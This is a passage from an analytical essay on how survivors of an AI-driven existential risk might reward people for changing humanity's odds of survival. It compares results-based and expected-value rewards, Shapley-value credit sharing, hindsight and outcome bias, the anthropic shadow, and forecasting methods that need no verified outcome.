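A reward for results could therefore end a pause that would otherwise hold. In this example, a reward for the saviour worth 43% as much as ordinary survival would raise the winner's advantage above 0.3.

Models differ on whether rivals should know each other's progress. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once, so knowing that a rival is close only tempts them to lower it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can react to each other, and a safe pace is harder to maintain if new capabilities stay hidden for a while, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. This seems closer to how AI companies behave, since they can watch each other and change their plans. If so, openness is more likely to help than to hurt.

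*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of the danger comes from the prize. It models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs finish this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they instead shared the pace that maximized their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%. The labs race partly because each wants the prize and partly because each counts only its own losses from a catastrophe.

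Removing the contest for the prize first, with the second problem still in place, would close more than 90% of the gap between 75% and 4.1%. Removing it second would close less of the gap, and Gan's average over the two orders is 65%. The average is 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

This suggests that the way humanity rewards the winner could matter a lot. But the 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest in the model so that the labs would race at that speed. Gan therefore calculated how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, and did not measure how strong it actually is.

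### How people behave

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) reports that studies of environmental liability find strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem, and cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling, bankruptcy and environmental risk among others. It adds that requiring companies to buy insurance can help, because an insurer can charge a risky company more in advance.

But the owners of these companies survive a failure and can often start again. The evidence supports the claim that people take less care when others bear the loss, but it cannot show how much less care they would take if failure would also kill them.

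*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with leading language models in a laboratory game about AI companies racing each other. In each round, a company can make a safe move, which costs money and advances it by 1, or an unsafe move, which advances it by 1.5. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds, and the company in front wins a prize of 100. The winner may then lose everything it has earned, with a probability that rises with each unsafe move it made. In a ten-round race, one unsafe move is enough to beat a rival that always plays safe, by 10.5 to 10.

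People's strategies varied more than those of the models, which tended towards extremes. But a setback in this game ruins only the winner, while the loser keeps its earnings. The game therefore tests how people weigh a prize against a private loss, and it includes no disaster that harms a careful player because of someone else. The surveys of athletes come closer in one respect, because they were about risking one's own life.

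The evidence from business may also make the problem look easier to control than it would be when the risk is human extinction, because lenders and insurers can study past failures and raise their prices, but there is no earlier human extinction to study.

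## How would rewards for expected value change the choice?

Under an expected-value reward, the head of the AI company would earn nothing by launching, even if her system worked, because launching lowers humanity's chance of survival from 15% to 10%. She would also earn nothing by standing aside, which keeps the chance at 15%. She therefore compares 0.10 × s with 0.15 × s, where s is again what ordinary survival is worth to her, and if she is selfish, she stands aside.

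The survivors can get this result without fining her, because her share is zero however much they promise to people who improve the odds. But this removes only the temptation that the reward created. If she wants to shape the future herself, she still has that reason to launch. If she wrongly believes that her system has a 20% chance of working, she may also expect a reward for launching, unless she knows that the survivors will use better estimates than hers.

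### Choosing the baseline

The survivors must compare launching with the 15% chance that humanity would otherwise have had. Suppose they instead credited her with "a 10% chance of rescue". This sounds like an expected value, and it is a judgment ex ante, but it leaves out the rival. If the credit for a certain rescue is worth K to her, the credit for a 10% chance is worth 0.10 × K in advance. She then launches when

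0.10 × s + 0.10 × K > 0.15 × s,

or K > 0.5 × s. This is the same threshold as under a results-based reward, so averaging over the possible outcomes has achieved nothing.

With a baseline of zero, she gets credit for her own 10% chance but none for standing aside for a rival with a 15% chance. The survivors could fix this by crediting her with 15% for standing aside, but they would then owe the same to everyone else who could have launched something worse and didn't. If the baseline is instead what would have happened without her action, they owe nothing to people who don't change the odds.

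She might try to lower the baseline by driving the rival out of business before she launches, so that nobody else can save the world. Judged by itself, the launch would then raise the chance of survival from zero to 10%. The survivors can deal with this by judging all her actions together, which restores the comparison of 10% with 15%. The case is harder if an ally ruins the rival for her without her knowledge, because her launch would then really improve the situation she faced.

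In conservation markets, payments can depend heavily on the baseline. Forest carbon projects sell credits for preventing deforestation, so the owners earn more if they can show that the forest would otherwise have disappeared quickly. Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, combined six independent evaluations of 44 such projects. Most of the projects reduced deforestation, but together they claimed 10.7 times as much reduction as the evaluations supported. The researchers blame biased choices of comparison areas and modelling methods. *A framework for unit-level biodiversity credit integrity and market-level governance* says such credits are nicknamed "hot air" and warns that biodiversity markets could have the same problem.

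Swinfield and colleagues want assessors to check each project afterwards against a credible comparison. Assessors can compare one forest with similar land elsewhere, but the survivors of a danger to the whole planet would have no similar planet to compare with Earth.

### How much the survivors should pay

The 2023 exchange has no formula for the payment, but one follows from the fact that the survivors can pay only if there are survivors. Let p be the chance of survival given what a person does, and p0 the baseline chance. As before, K is how much she would value the reward for turning certain doom into certain survival. An improvement of p − p0 should therefore be worth K × (p − p0) to her in advance. A payment worth R, which she receives only if humanity survives, is worth p × R in advance. Setting these equal gives

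R = K × (p − p0)/p.

| Effect on the chance of survival | Worth in advance | Payment if humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| Raises it from 15% to 20% | 0.05K | 0.25K |
| Lowers it from 15% to 10% | −0.05K | −0.5K |
| Raises it from 0.1% to 1% | 0.009K | 0.9K |
| Raises it from 90% to 95% | 0.05K | about 0.053K |

The second row shows the company head's launch. If it succeeds, she is alive and owes half of K, though the survivors may decide not to collect. The person in the third row improves the odds by less than one percentage point but receives almost all of K, because she has only a 1% chance of receiving anything. The people in the first and last rows improve the odds equally, but the payment is much smaller where survival was likely anyway.

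With this formula, a selfish person's total prospects are

p × s + K × (p − p0).

Both parts increase with p, so the best option for her is also the one that gives humanity the best chance, however large K is. This remains true even if the survivors waive all charges, because lowering the odds still lowers her own chance of being alive. Unlike a results-based reward, which has to be small to be safe, this one could be very large, provided that the assessors get the probabilities right.

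Ought's *Markets for microtasks with uncertain rewards* describes a similar method for a much smaller problem. Someone wants to spend $100 to improve a Wikipedia page, which receives about 500 edits over a month. Checking what an edit is worth may cost more than the edit itself, so the payer can check each edit with a small probability, ε, and pay r/ε for any checked edit that is worth r. With a 1% chance of a check, an edit worth 20 cents earns either $20 or nothing, which is 20 cents on average.

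Survival plays the same role in the survivors' formula as the check does in Ought's. However, the Wikipedia payer chooses ε, and a bad edit doesn't make a check less likely, while the survivors have to estimate p, which depends partly on what the person did.

Lawyers divide by a probability too. If only a quarter of violations are punished, the penalty has to be four times the harm to deter people properly. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, calls this the multiplier principle, and argues that it generally doesn't work as intended when courts base the multiplier on an average probability instead of the facts of each case. The survivors could make the same mistake by dividing everyone's credit by the same 15%. This would make almost no difference to a programmer who changed the odds by one in a million, but someone who raised them from 15% to 60% would get 3K instead of the correct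 0.75K.

### Did she make the difference?

The fraction (p − p0)/p is often the probability that a researcher's work saved the world, given that the world survived. Imagine 100 worlds in which a researcher raises the chance of survival from 15% to 20%. About 20 worlds survive, and 15 of them would have survived without her. People in a surviving world who know nothing else should therefore think there is a one in four chance that her work saved them, and the formula gives her a quarter of K.

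Epidemiologists use the same fraction to estimate how likely it is that an exposure caused someone's illness. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) calls it the excess risk ratio and gives two conditions under which it equals the probability that the outcome would not have happened without the action. The action must never prevent the outcome, and other differences between cases with and without the action must not distort the comparison. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) points out that when both conditions hold, this probability is at least 50% only if the action at least doubles the chance of the outcome. So a person would have to at least double humanity's chance of survival to earn half of K.

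The company head does not meet the first condition, because launching can destroy a world that the rival would have saved. If the two projects are independent and hers succeeds, there is an 85% chance that she made the difference, so survivors who considered only that chance would pay her 0.85K. But for every 10 worlds that survive her launch, it destroys 13.5 that the rival would have saved, or 1.35 per surviving world. Subtracting 1.35 from 0.85 gives −0.5, the figure in the table.

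The researcher, in contrast, can only help, so her average reward is the same under either rule. A results-based reward gives her K in the 5 worlds she saved and nothing in the 15 that would have survived anyway. An expected-value reward gives her 0.25K in each of the 20. If her method fails and another team's method saves everyone, the survivors still reward her for a good attempt.

The company head clearly loses from the change, since she gets nothing even though she may have saved everyone alive. Someone who publishes a mathematical puzzle for fun and later learns that it contained the key to making AI safe also loses. A results-based reward might make him rich. But he had no reason to expect his puzzle to help, so paying him would mostly express gratitude and would do little to make anyone else more helpful.

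### When two people are both necessary

Even if everyone agrees on the probabilities, individual credits may not add up to the right total. Suppose Ann designs a test for dangerous AI systems and Ben persuades governments to require it, and together they raise the chance of survival from 15% to 25%. If either had not acted, the chance would have stayed at 15%, so each can claim the whole increase of ten percentage points. The formula gives each of them 0.4K, or 0.8K in total, for an improvement that would have earned a single person 0.4K.

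Rewards for expected value can lead people to choose worse projects if each person gets credit for everything that would not have happened without her. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of two donors with $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project that does 15 units of good and needs both donations, or each fund a separate project that does 10 units. The separate projects do more good, 20 units in total instead of 15, but each donor would get credit for 15 units for the joint project and only 10 for a separate one.

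Credits can also add up to too little. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, so the world would still have had it if one of them hadn't, and by this measure neither deserves any credit. Sempere applies the same reasoning to harm. If ten people release a dangerous AI model and the first release does all the damage, each of them can say that the other nine would have caused it anyway.

Sempere recommends the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among the people who produced it. A person's Shapley value is the average amount the total rises when she joins, taken over every order in which the contributors could join one at a time. Ann adds nothing if she joins before Ben and ten points if she joins after him, so her average is five points. Ben's is the same, and each of them gets 0.2K if humanity survives.

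The shares can be unequal. Suppose some companies would have used Ann's test voluntarily, so that her work alone would have raised the chance of survival to 17%. She now adds two points if she comes first and ten if she comes second, for an average of six. Ben adds nothing if he comes first and eight if he comes second, for an average of four, so the total is still ten.

The Shapley value would again tempt the company head to launch. Suppose humanity is doomed if neither project launches, as in Collman's example. If she joins first, she raises the chance of survival from zero to 10%. If she joins after the rival, she lowers it from 15% to 10%. These changes average to a gain of 2.5 points, so the survivors would give her 0.25K even though her launch made everyone less safe. She would launch if K were more than twice s, which is a higher threshold than under a results-based reward.

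One way to avoid this is to calculate each person's Shapley value and difference from the baseline, and use the lower figure. The company head then gets −5 points instead of 2.5, while Ann and Ben still get five each in the simple case. The ten people who released the AI model are each responsible for a tenth of the damage. Newton and Leibniz would get nothing if each was certain to invent calculus, but they would get credit if their success was uncertain ex ante. If each had an independent 60% chance of success, the second mathematician raised the chance that somebody would succeed from 60% to 84%, so each would get credit for 24 percentage points.

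Dividing a fixed total also weakens people's incentives. If Ann and Ben split every gain equally, she will skip an hour of work that costs her $70 and adds $100 to the value of the project, since her share is only $50. To make her weigh costs and benefits correctly, somebody has to pay her the full $100, and pay Ben the same way. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* gives a short version of the argument: each person must receive the whole of any extra dollar, but their shares of it can add up to only one dollar. This version covers only shares that change smoothly with output, but Border also gives a more general proof.

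Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, concluded that someone outside the team should run a scheme whose payments don't have to equal the output. The survivors could run such a scheme by raising K, since survival is worth far more to them than the rewards they would plausibly pay. Doubling K would give Ann and Ben the full value of their work, but if a hundred people were all necessary, the survivors would have to raise it a hundredfold.

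Bachrach, Syrgkanis and Vojnović (2013) reached a more encouraging result in *Incentives and Efficiency in Uncertain Collaborative Environments*. They studied people who divide their effort among several projects, such as questions on an online forum, and share the value of each project. If everyone gets at least as much as they add to a project, the group produces at least half the greatest possible value in any equilibrium. Splitting by Shapley value meets this condition. But the proof assumes that contributions never reduce a project's value, and that each one adds less as others accumulate. The company head's case violates the first assumption, and Ann and Ben's case violates the second.

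Shapley values also take a lot of work to calculate. With 30 contributors there are more than a billion possible groups, so assessors would have to rely on a sample. Each contributor's credit also depends on who counts as one contributor. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity's reminders lead 500,000 more people to use a government's vaccination service. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity gets credit for 250,000 of those people. If it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary, the charity's credit falls to about 45,000. A company that expected a reward would therefore have a reason to present itself as many small companies.

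### Pay that may never arrive

People generally dislike risky pay. Ought acknowledges that its scheme would make payments vary enormously, and that real workers would mind. An expected-value reward is less risky than a results-based one, since the researcher gets 0.25K in every world where humanity survives instead of K in a quarter of them. But she still gets nothing in the 80% of cases where humanity dies.

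The formula allows for this if R measures what the payment is worth to her, but the payment may have to be surprisingly large. Suppose a programmer gives up a fifth of a year's consumption to work on safety, and expects humanity to survive with a probability of 15%. If she cared only about the average amount of money, a payment of 1.3 years' consumption if humanity survives would make up for it. In the formula from Jones, a year at c times today's consumption is worth 7 − 1/c, so her sacrifice lowers the value of her year by 0.25. She therefore needs a gain of about 1.67 if humanity survives. Doubling her consumption adds 0.5 a year, so the survivors would have to double it for more than three years, paying her about 2.5 times as much as if she cared only about the average.

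When the odds are long, even unlimited money may not be enough. If humanity's chance of survival is only 1%, the same sacrifice requires a gain of 25, and under this formula unlimited luxury adds only 1 a year, so the programmer would need 25 years of it. Paying her in advance would avoid the problem, if someone were willing to do it.

### Tiny chances of vast value

So far the calculations have treated survival as all or nothing. This limits what anyone can earn, because nobody can raise the chance of survival by more than 100 percentage points. It also means that someone who raises it by one in a trillion earns almost nothing. But expected social value includes all the good an action might do, and some futures could be far better than others.

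Suppose an engineer raises the chance of a future containing 10 billion lives by five percentage points. Her expected contribution is 500 million lives. A dreamer has a plan with one chance in a trillion of leading to a future with a trillion trillion lives. His expected contribution is a trillion lives, so under expected-value rewards he deserves 2,000 times as much as she does. The survivors would owe him this reward even if his plan failed, as it almost certainly would. This is a disadvantage of ignoring results, since a results-based reward would give him nothing unless the plan worked.

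The dreamer's figures may be too high even if his plan could work. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such calculations often ignore the other dangers humanity will face later. If 10 billion people live in each century for a billion years, the total is 100 million billion lives. But if each century has a 1% chance of extinction, humanity can expect to last only about 100 centuries, and the total falls to around a trillion. Correcting the estimates reduces the problem, but a dreamer can always describe an even larger future.

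Philosophers have no solution without drawbacks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then one that gives 100 years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them, the person has less than one chance in a billion trillion of getting an unimaginably long life.

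Beckstead and Thomas call it reckless to accept every trade, because doing so gives up a sure thing for almost no chance of something better. They call it timid to stop at some point, because that means refusing an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. They find both recklessness and timidity hard to accept, but the only way to avoid both is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

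The survivors could base their payments on timidity without deciding whether it is correct as a theory of value. They might count every future in which humanity survives and does reasonably well as equally good, so that no plan could earn more than K. The dreamer's credit would then shrink to about a trillionth of K, divided by the chance of survival. But nobody would earn anything for turning a good future into a vastly better one.

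Even with this limit, small credits could add up to an absurd total. If a million people each claimed to have raised the chance of survival by one in a million, their claims would add up to turning certain doom into certain survival. The assessors could check such claims against the overall change. If everyone's efforts together raised the chance from 15% to 20%, their credits could total only five percentage points.

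## How could survivors judge a risk that did not come true?

The payment formula needs humanity's chance of survival given what a person did, and its chance otherwise. The examples so far assumed these numbers. Real survivors would know only that the company head launched her system and that it worked, so they would have to estimate afterwards how likely it had been to work. They would also have to decide whose odds to use, since the head, her engineers and someone who understood the system perfectly could each give a different figure.

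### Whose probability counts?

Suppose the head thought her system had a 90% chance of working, but her evidence supported only 10%, and everyone agrees that the rival's chance was 15%. If the survivors go by her own belief, she gets (0.90 − 0.15)/0.90 of K under the formula, or about 0.83K. Someone who launched the same system knowing it had a 10% chance would get nothing. This standard rewards overconfidence and gives people a reason to avoid anyone who might correct them.

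The survivors might prefer to use the true probability. This would work for a lottery, but much of the danger from a new AI system may come from logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a fact that is already fixed. Someone who has not calculated the trillionth digit of pi can reasonably say it has a 50% chance of being even, but the digit would be the same if history were rerun. Similarly, a method for making AI safe may already be sound or unsound before anybody tries it.

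This distinction came up in October 2023, later in the thread where Collman made his original objection. Another participant, Tamsin Leake, wanted good incentives without harsh punishments. She suggested that everyone should start with an equal share of influence over the future and lose whatever fraction of it matched the fraction of timelines their actions destroyed. A timeline is one of the ways history could continue after the action. Someone who doomed two-thirds of them would keep a third of their share, and nobody's share could fall below zero.

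If the danger were like a roll of the dice, a gambler with a 20% chance of saving the world would doom 80% of timelines and keep only 20% of a share. Collman replied that real gambles are different. In his example, there is an 80% chance that about 99% of timelines die and a 20% chance that the gambler saves about 99% of them. The table assumes that the remaining 1% have the opposite outcome in each case.

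| | Sound plan | Unsound plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the plan is like this | 20% | 80% |
| Timelines that survive if it is | 99% | 1% |
| Chance of both this kind of plan and survival | 19.8% | 0.8% |

Humanity's overall chance of survival is 20.6%, so nearly four gambles in five end in disaster. But if humanity does survive, the chance that the plan was sound is 19.8/20.6, or about 96%. If it was sound, the survivors would find that the gambler had doomed only 1% of timelines. On average, a gambler who survives keeps about 95% of a share, so a rule meant to take away about four-fifths of it takes only about a twentieth.

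Like the equal bonus for every survivor, Leake's rule doesn't create a new temptation, because people who stand aside also keep a whole share. But it does little to restrain someone who already wants to gamble for glory or control. Collman also doubted that it would encourage selfish people to save the world, unless failing to save it counted as destroying it, in which case almost everyone would lose nearly all their influence.

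An expected-value reward has the same problem if it uses the true probability. Suppose the head's system turns out to be sound, and its true chance of working was 99%. The formula then gives her (0.99 − 0.15)/0.99 of K, or about 0.85K. That is almost exactly what she could expect after a success under a results-based reward, so the survivors would have restored the original temptation.

Collman's own standard avoids both problems by rewarding people for the value that their information and reasoning could justify. The head would get nothing for launching a system with a justified chance of 10%, even if it later proved sound.

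This standard needs a limit on how much reasoning it expects. A perfect reasoner with unlimited time and the full design might be able to prove the design sound or unsound, and the justified probability would then equal the true one again. Collman referred to the "correct" level of logical uncertainty but didn't say how to find it. A practical limit might be what a competent person could have worked out with the time and money available.

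The limit matters because people can often reduce logical uncertainty before they take a risk, which they cannot do with a roll of the dice. Suppose an easy test would show whether the head's system is sound, a sound system always works, and its soundness is unrelated to the rival's prospects. If she launches only when the system passes and otherwise stands aside, humanity's chance of survival is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 23.5%, compared with 15% with the rival alone. The formula would give her about 0.36K for this. The survivors should therefore consider what she could easily have found out, as well as what she knew.

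### Judges who know how it ended

People find it hard to ignore an outcome once they know it. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, a reprint of a 1975 article), Fischhoff gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the chances of four possible outcomes without learning which had happened. Four other groups each read the same description with a different outcome added at the end, so three of the four read a false one.

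Students who read that the British had won put the chance of a British victory at 57%, compared with 34% among students who read no ending. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, and in all of them those who had read an outcome rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. When he asked another group to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, the average increase was still 9.2 points.

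Fischhoff also calculated that hearing of an outcome roughly doubled its perceived odds. If this happened to the survivors, they would raise the head's chance of success from 10% to about 18%, but they would have no similar reason to raise the rival's 15%, because the rival never launched. The formula would then pay the head about one-sixth of K, and she would launch if K were worth more than about three times as much to her as ordinary survival. An average amount of hindsight bias could therefore bring back the temptation to launch if the rewards were large.

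Later research casts some doubt on the size of hindsight bias. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work and two failures. The successful one, with 890 participants, found an average difference of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference in its main analysis. When the researchers pooled all the comparisons, the difference was only 0.12 standard deviations.

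The bias is probably real, then, but survivors couldn't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own review of the field, reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them to reconstruct their earlier point of view might work. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who first judged an outcome with hindsight gave it an average probability of 59%, then lowered this to 49% when the researchers asked them to judge it as if in foresight. Assessors might therefore do better if they had to give both figures.

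After an outcome, people are partly right to raise their estimate of how likely it was. Fischhoff and Beyth describe an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. Someone draws five times, putting the ball back each time, and the first four draws give two of each colour. If the fifth is blue, it is reasonable to conclude that the chance of drawing blue was higher than 50%. In the same way, survivors who see the head's system work should think better of it. But they shouldn't use this new opinion to set her reward, because she didn't know the result when she chose.

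Assessors who know the right probabilities may still judge a decision by its result. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3, meaning incorrect and inexcusable, to 3, meaning clearly correct. In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although they knew about the 8% risk in both cases.

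Each student rated both versions at different points in the questionnaire, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, avoided this by showing each of 692 people only one version. The differences were much larger, at 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, depending on whether the patient or the physician made the decision. Even among people who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was 0.64. This evidence is more consistent than the evidence on hindsight, and it suggests that assessors who sincerely accept the principle of expected-value rewards may still fail to apply it.

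Survivors who judged gambles by their results would err only in the gambler's favour, because they would only ever assess gambles that hadn't killed them. In most other settings, the errors would go both ways. A hospital that judged surgeons by results, for example, would be too harsh on the unlucky and too generous to the lucky. Survivors might also be less inclined to look closely, since, as Baron and Hershey remark, people rarely set up inquiries into decisions that turned out well.

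Judges can also reach the wrong reward by sensible reasoning. Baron and Hershey note that an outcome can be evidence of what the decision-maker knew. Suppose the survivors think the head was equally likely to have had secret test results, which would have justified a 50% chance of success, or no results, which would have left it at 10%. Once her system works, she is five times as likely to have had the results as not. If the survivors therefore assume she had them, they will pay her (0.50 − 0.15)/0.50 of K, or 0.7K.

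But a head who has no test results can predict this. She has a 10% chance of collecting 0.7K, so she will launch if she values K at more than about 0.71 times ordinary survival. Her bluff works even though the survivors made no mistake about the probabilities. To prevent it, they would have to credit only evidence she recorded before launching, and assume that any secret results she claims afterwards did not exist.

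Courts and hospitals can sometimes hide the result from an expert who reviews a decision. Human survivors would know that the disaster hadn't happened, but they could hide from reviewers which of several plans had worked. If advanced AI does the assessing, as Hubinger imagined, the survivors could in principle use a system trained only on records from before the danger passed, so that it wouldn't know the outcome.

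### Does surviving hide the danger?

Nobody can find a catastrophe in their own past that killed everyone, so the historical record has a gap that even careful judges cannot fill. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called this gap the anthropic shadow in a 2010 paper, and argued that it makes people underestimate such dangers. Ćirković had already described the effect with a simple model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), and called the resulting error anthropic overconfidence.

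Suppose intelligent life could exist today on 1,000 planets, and each has had a 50% chance of a great catastrophe. A planet that had a catastrophe has only a 10% chance of having observers today. About 500 planets escape and have observers, and about 50 more have observers despite a catastrophe. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9%, have a catastrophe in their past. Observers who took 9% as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

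The philosopher Teruji Thomas argued in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the historical record does not mislead survivors in this way. Another 1,000 imaginary planets, each with only a 10% chance of catastrophe, show how he could be right. About 900 escape, and 10 have observers despite a catastrophe. Suppose an observer finds no catastrophe in her planet's past and wonders which group it belongs to. The safe group has about 900 inhabited planets with clean records and the dangerous group has 500, so her planet's clean record favours the safe group by 1.8 to 1. An astronomer watching from somewhere completely safe would reach the same conclusion about her planet, so she has no bias to correct.

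The anthropic shadow returns if she takes her own existence for granted and considers only how common clean records are among inhabited planets. In the safe group, 99% of inhabited planets have clean records, compared with 91% in the dangerous group. That is a ratio of about 1.09 to 1, so her clean record is almost no evidence that her planet is in the safe group. The dispute is therefore about whether her existence counts as evidence.

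It seems right to count survival as evidence about the company head's gamble, because people were alive before the launch and could have died. Someone who survives a risky operation learns something about the surgeon in the same way. But survival is evidence about how dangerous her system was, and she didn't have that evidence when she chose to launch.

The dispute matters more if she justified launching by pointing to earlier successes. Suppose she had already launched five systems without harm. If each launch carried a 10% risk of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all five would have been 59%. Five successes therefore favour the view that launches are perfectly safe by only 1.7 to 1 without an anthropic shadow, and by less with one, so her record would be a poor defence in either case.

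### Forecasts that no outcome can score

Survivors could judge the risk much more easily if someone had written down the odds in advance, because people's memories of their own predictions are unreliable. Fischhoff and Beyth asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, and later asked them to recall their predictions. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

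A useful record would include the evidence and the alternatives as well as the final estimate, so that later assessors could check the reasoning. The head shouldn't make the official estimate herself, since a higher figure would earn her more. Outside forecasters don't have this incentive, though they need some other reason to be accurate.

Forecasting contests usually pay people whose predictions turn out to be close to what happened. This doesn't work when one of the possible outcomes is extinction. Suppose a forecaster thinks humanity has a 15% chance of survival, and the survivors have promised to reward accurate forecasts. Her best strategy is to say that survival is certain, because nobody will be left to check her forecast if it is wrong. Like the company head, she has an incentive to ignore the futures in which everyone dies.

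One way around this is to score forecasters against each other. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing skilled forecasters into separate groups and paying each person for predicting another group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work hard and estimate honestly, the best way to match them is to do the same. The organizers can pay everyone straight away because they don't need to know what happens.

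Karger and colleagues tested the idea on ten questions about subjects such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases, whose answers would soon be known. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. In the first, the most accurate forecasters would win $100. In the second, the money would go to those whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. In the third, the researchers awarded the money by lottery.

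On the main measure, where a lower score is better, the median forecaster scored −0.53 when paid for accuracy, −0.52 when paid for matching the panel and −0.34 in the lottery group. Those paid for accuracy did slightly better on a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes each person thought possible. But the superforecasters in the experiment were competing for accuracy prizes, so participants were trying to match people who had a direct incentive to be accurate. The experiment therefore didn't test what would happen if every group's pay depended only on another group's opinion, as it would for extinction.

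Karger and colleagues discuss several ways the method can fail. Forecasters might all settle on an easy answer, such as zero, and collect the prize. The researchers argue this wouldn't happen if everyone knew at least one person would always do the work properly. A forecaster who finds important evidence in an obscure language might also ignore it because she expects the other group to miss it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the evidence, the chance that all 50 miss it is about 0.5%.

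A brilliant argument that only one person understands is harder to deal with, because she loses money by acting on it. This would be a serious fault in a method for discovering the truth, but it matters less for rewards, since the survivors want to know what competent people could have concluded at the time. The method could still penalize someone who was right about a danger before her colleagues were, unless the assessors also considered her reasons.

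The survivors also have to word the questions carefully. If they ask for humanity's chance of survival "if the head launches", forecasters may reason that she will launch only if her tests go well, and give a high figure that doesn't measure the effect of launching. Karger and colleagues found the same problem with questions about mask mandates during the pandemic. Governments might be more likely to impose a mandate when deaths were already rising, so forecasters could expect more deaths with a mandate even if they thought masks saved lives. Their solution was to ask what would happen if the policy began immediately, with everything else unchanged. Forecasters could estimate the head's baseline and the effect of her launch in the same way.

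*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends reciprocal scoring for dangers of this kind, as a supplement to ordinary scoring. Another option is a prediction market that can settle without a verified outcome, as proposed in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023). Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, there is a small chance that the market closes. When it does, the organizers pay people according to how much closer they moved the forecast to the final one, except for the last few, who get a flat fee. To score 20 people on average and pay 5 a flat fee, the organizers set the chance of closing at 1 in 25.

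The last forecaster has seen everyone else's contribution, so her forecast can stand in for the truth. An early forecaster might want to mislead her, but many other people will add information before she forecasts. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if enough people do so, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by lying if everyone else is honest. Another equilibrium is for everyone to repeat the same meaningless number, but they would earn nothing for it.

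The proof assumes that forecasters start from the same beliefs and that their private information is independent given the true answer. Ordinary prediction markets need similar assumptions, but independence is doubtful for forecasts about a new AI system. If all the experts have read the same papers and share a blind spot, the last one will have it too. Srinivasan and colleagues also warn that very small probabilities of extreme outcomes may be hard to elicit, and that mistakes about them could be catastrophic.

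*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical, and compares a market settled at its own final prices to a bubble in an asset with no underlying value. It discusses an earlier market on whether scientific experiments would replicate, which the organizers settled this way because the replications took too long. Its predictions were right 75% of the time. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results, so this doesn't show that a market works when traders know their pay will depend only on its final prices.

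Consensus can replace an outcome only if the experts are not too biased to begin with. *Proof of principle for a self-governing prediction and forecasting reward algorithm* (Gonzalez-Hernandez, Marino and colleagues, 2023) simulates experts who vote on whether each prediction came true and earn points based on the majority's verdict. The group moved towards the truth when rewards had a strong influence and bias stayed below a threshold. But the simulated experts could see what had happened, even if some refused to accept it, while forecasters of extinction would have less evidence to correct them.

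Forecasters still disagree widely about extreme risks. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters and experts debated these risks for several months. In results published in 2025, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. Someone whose work cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth would therefore earn about eight times as much if the survivors used the experts' estimate instead of the superforecasters'.

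The institute's 2025 follow-up could not settle which group to believe. Both were about equally accurate on questions that had already been answered, and their accuracy showed no clear connection with their views on extinction. Both also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. For example, they thought it unlikely that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Survivors who relied on written forecasts would avoid hindsight, but they would still have to choose which forecasters to believe.

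### The Cuban missile crisis

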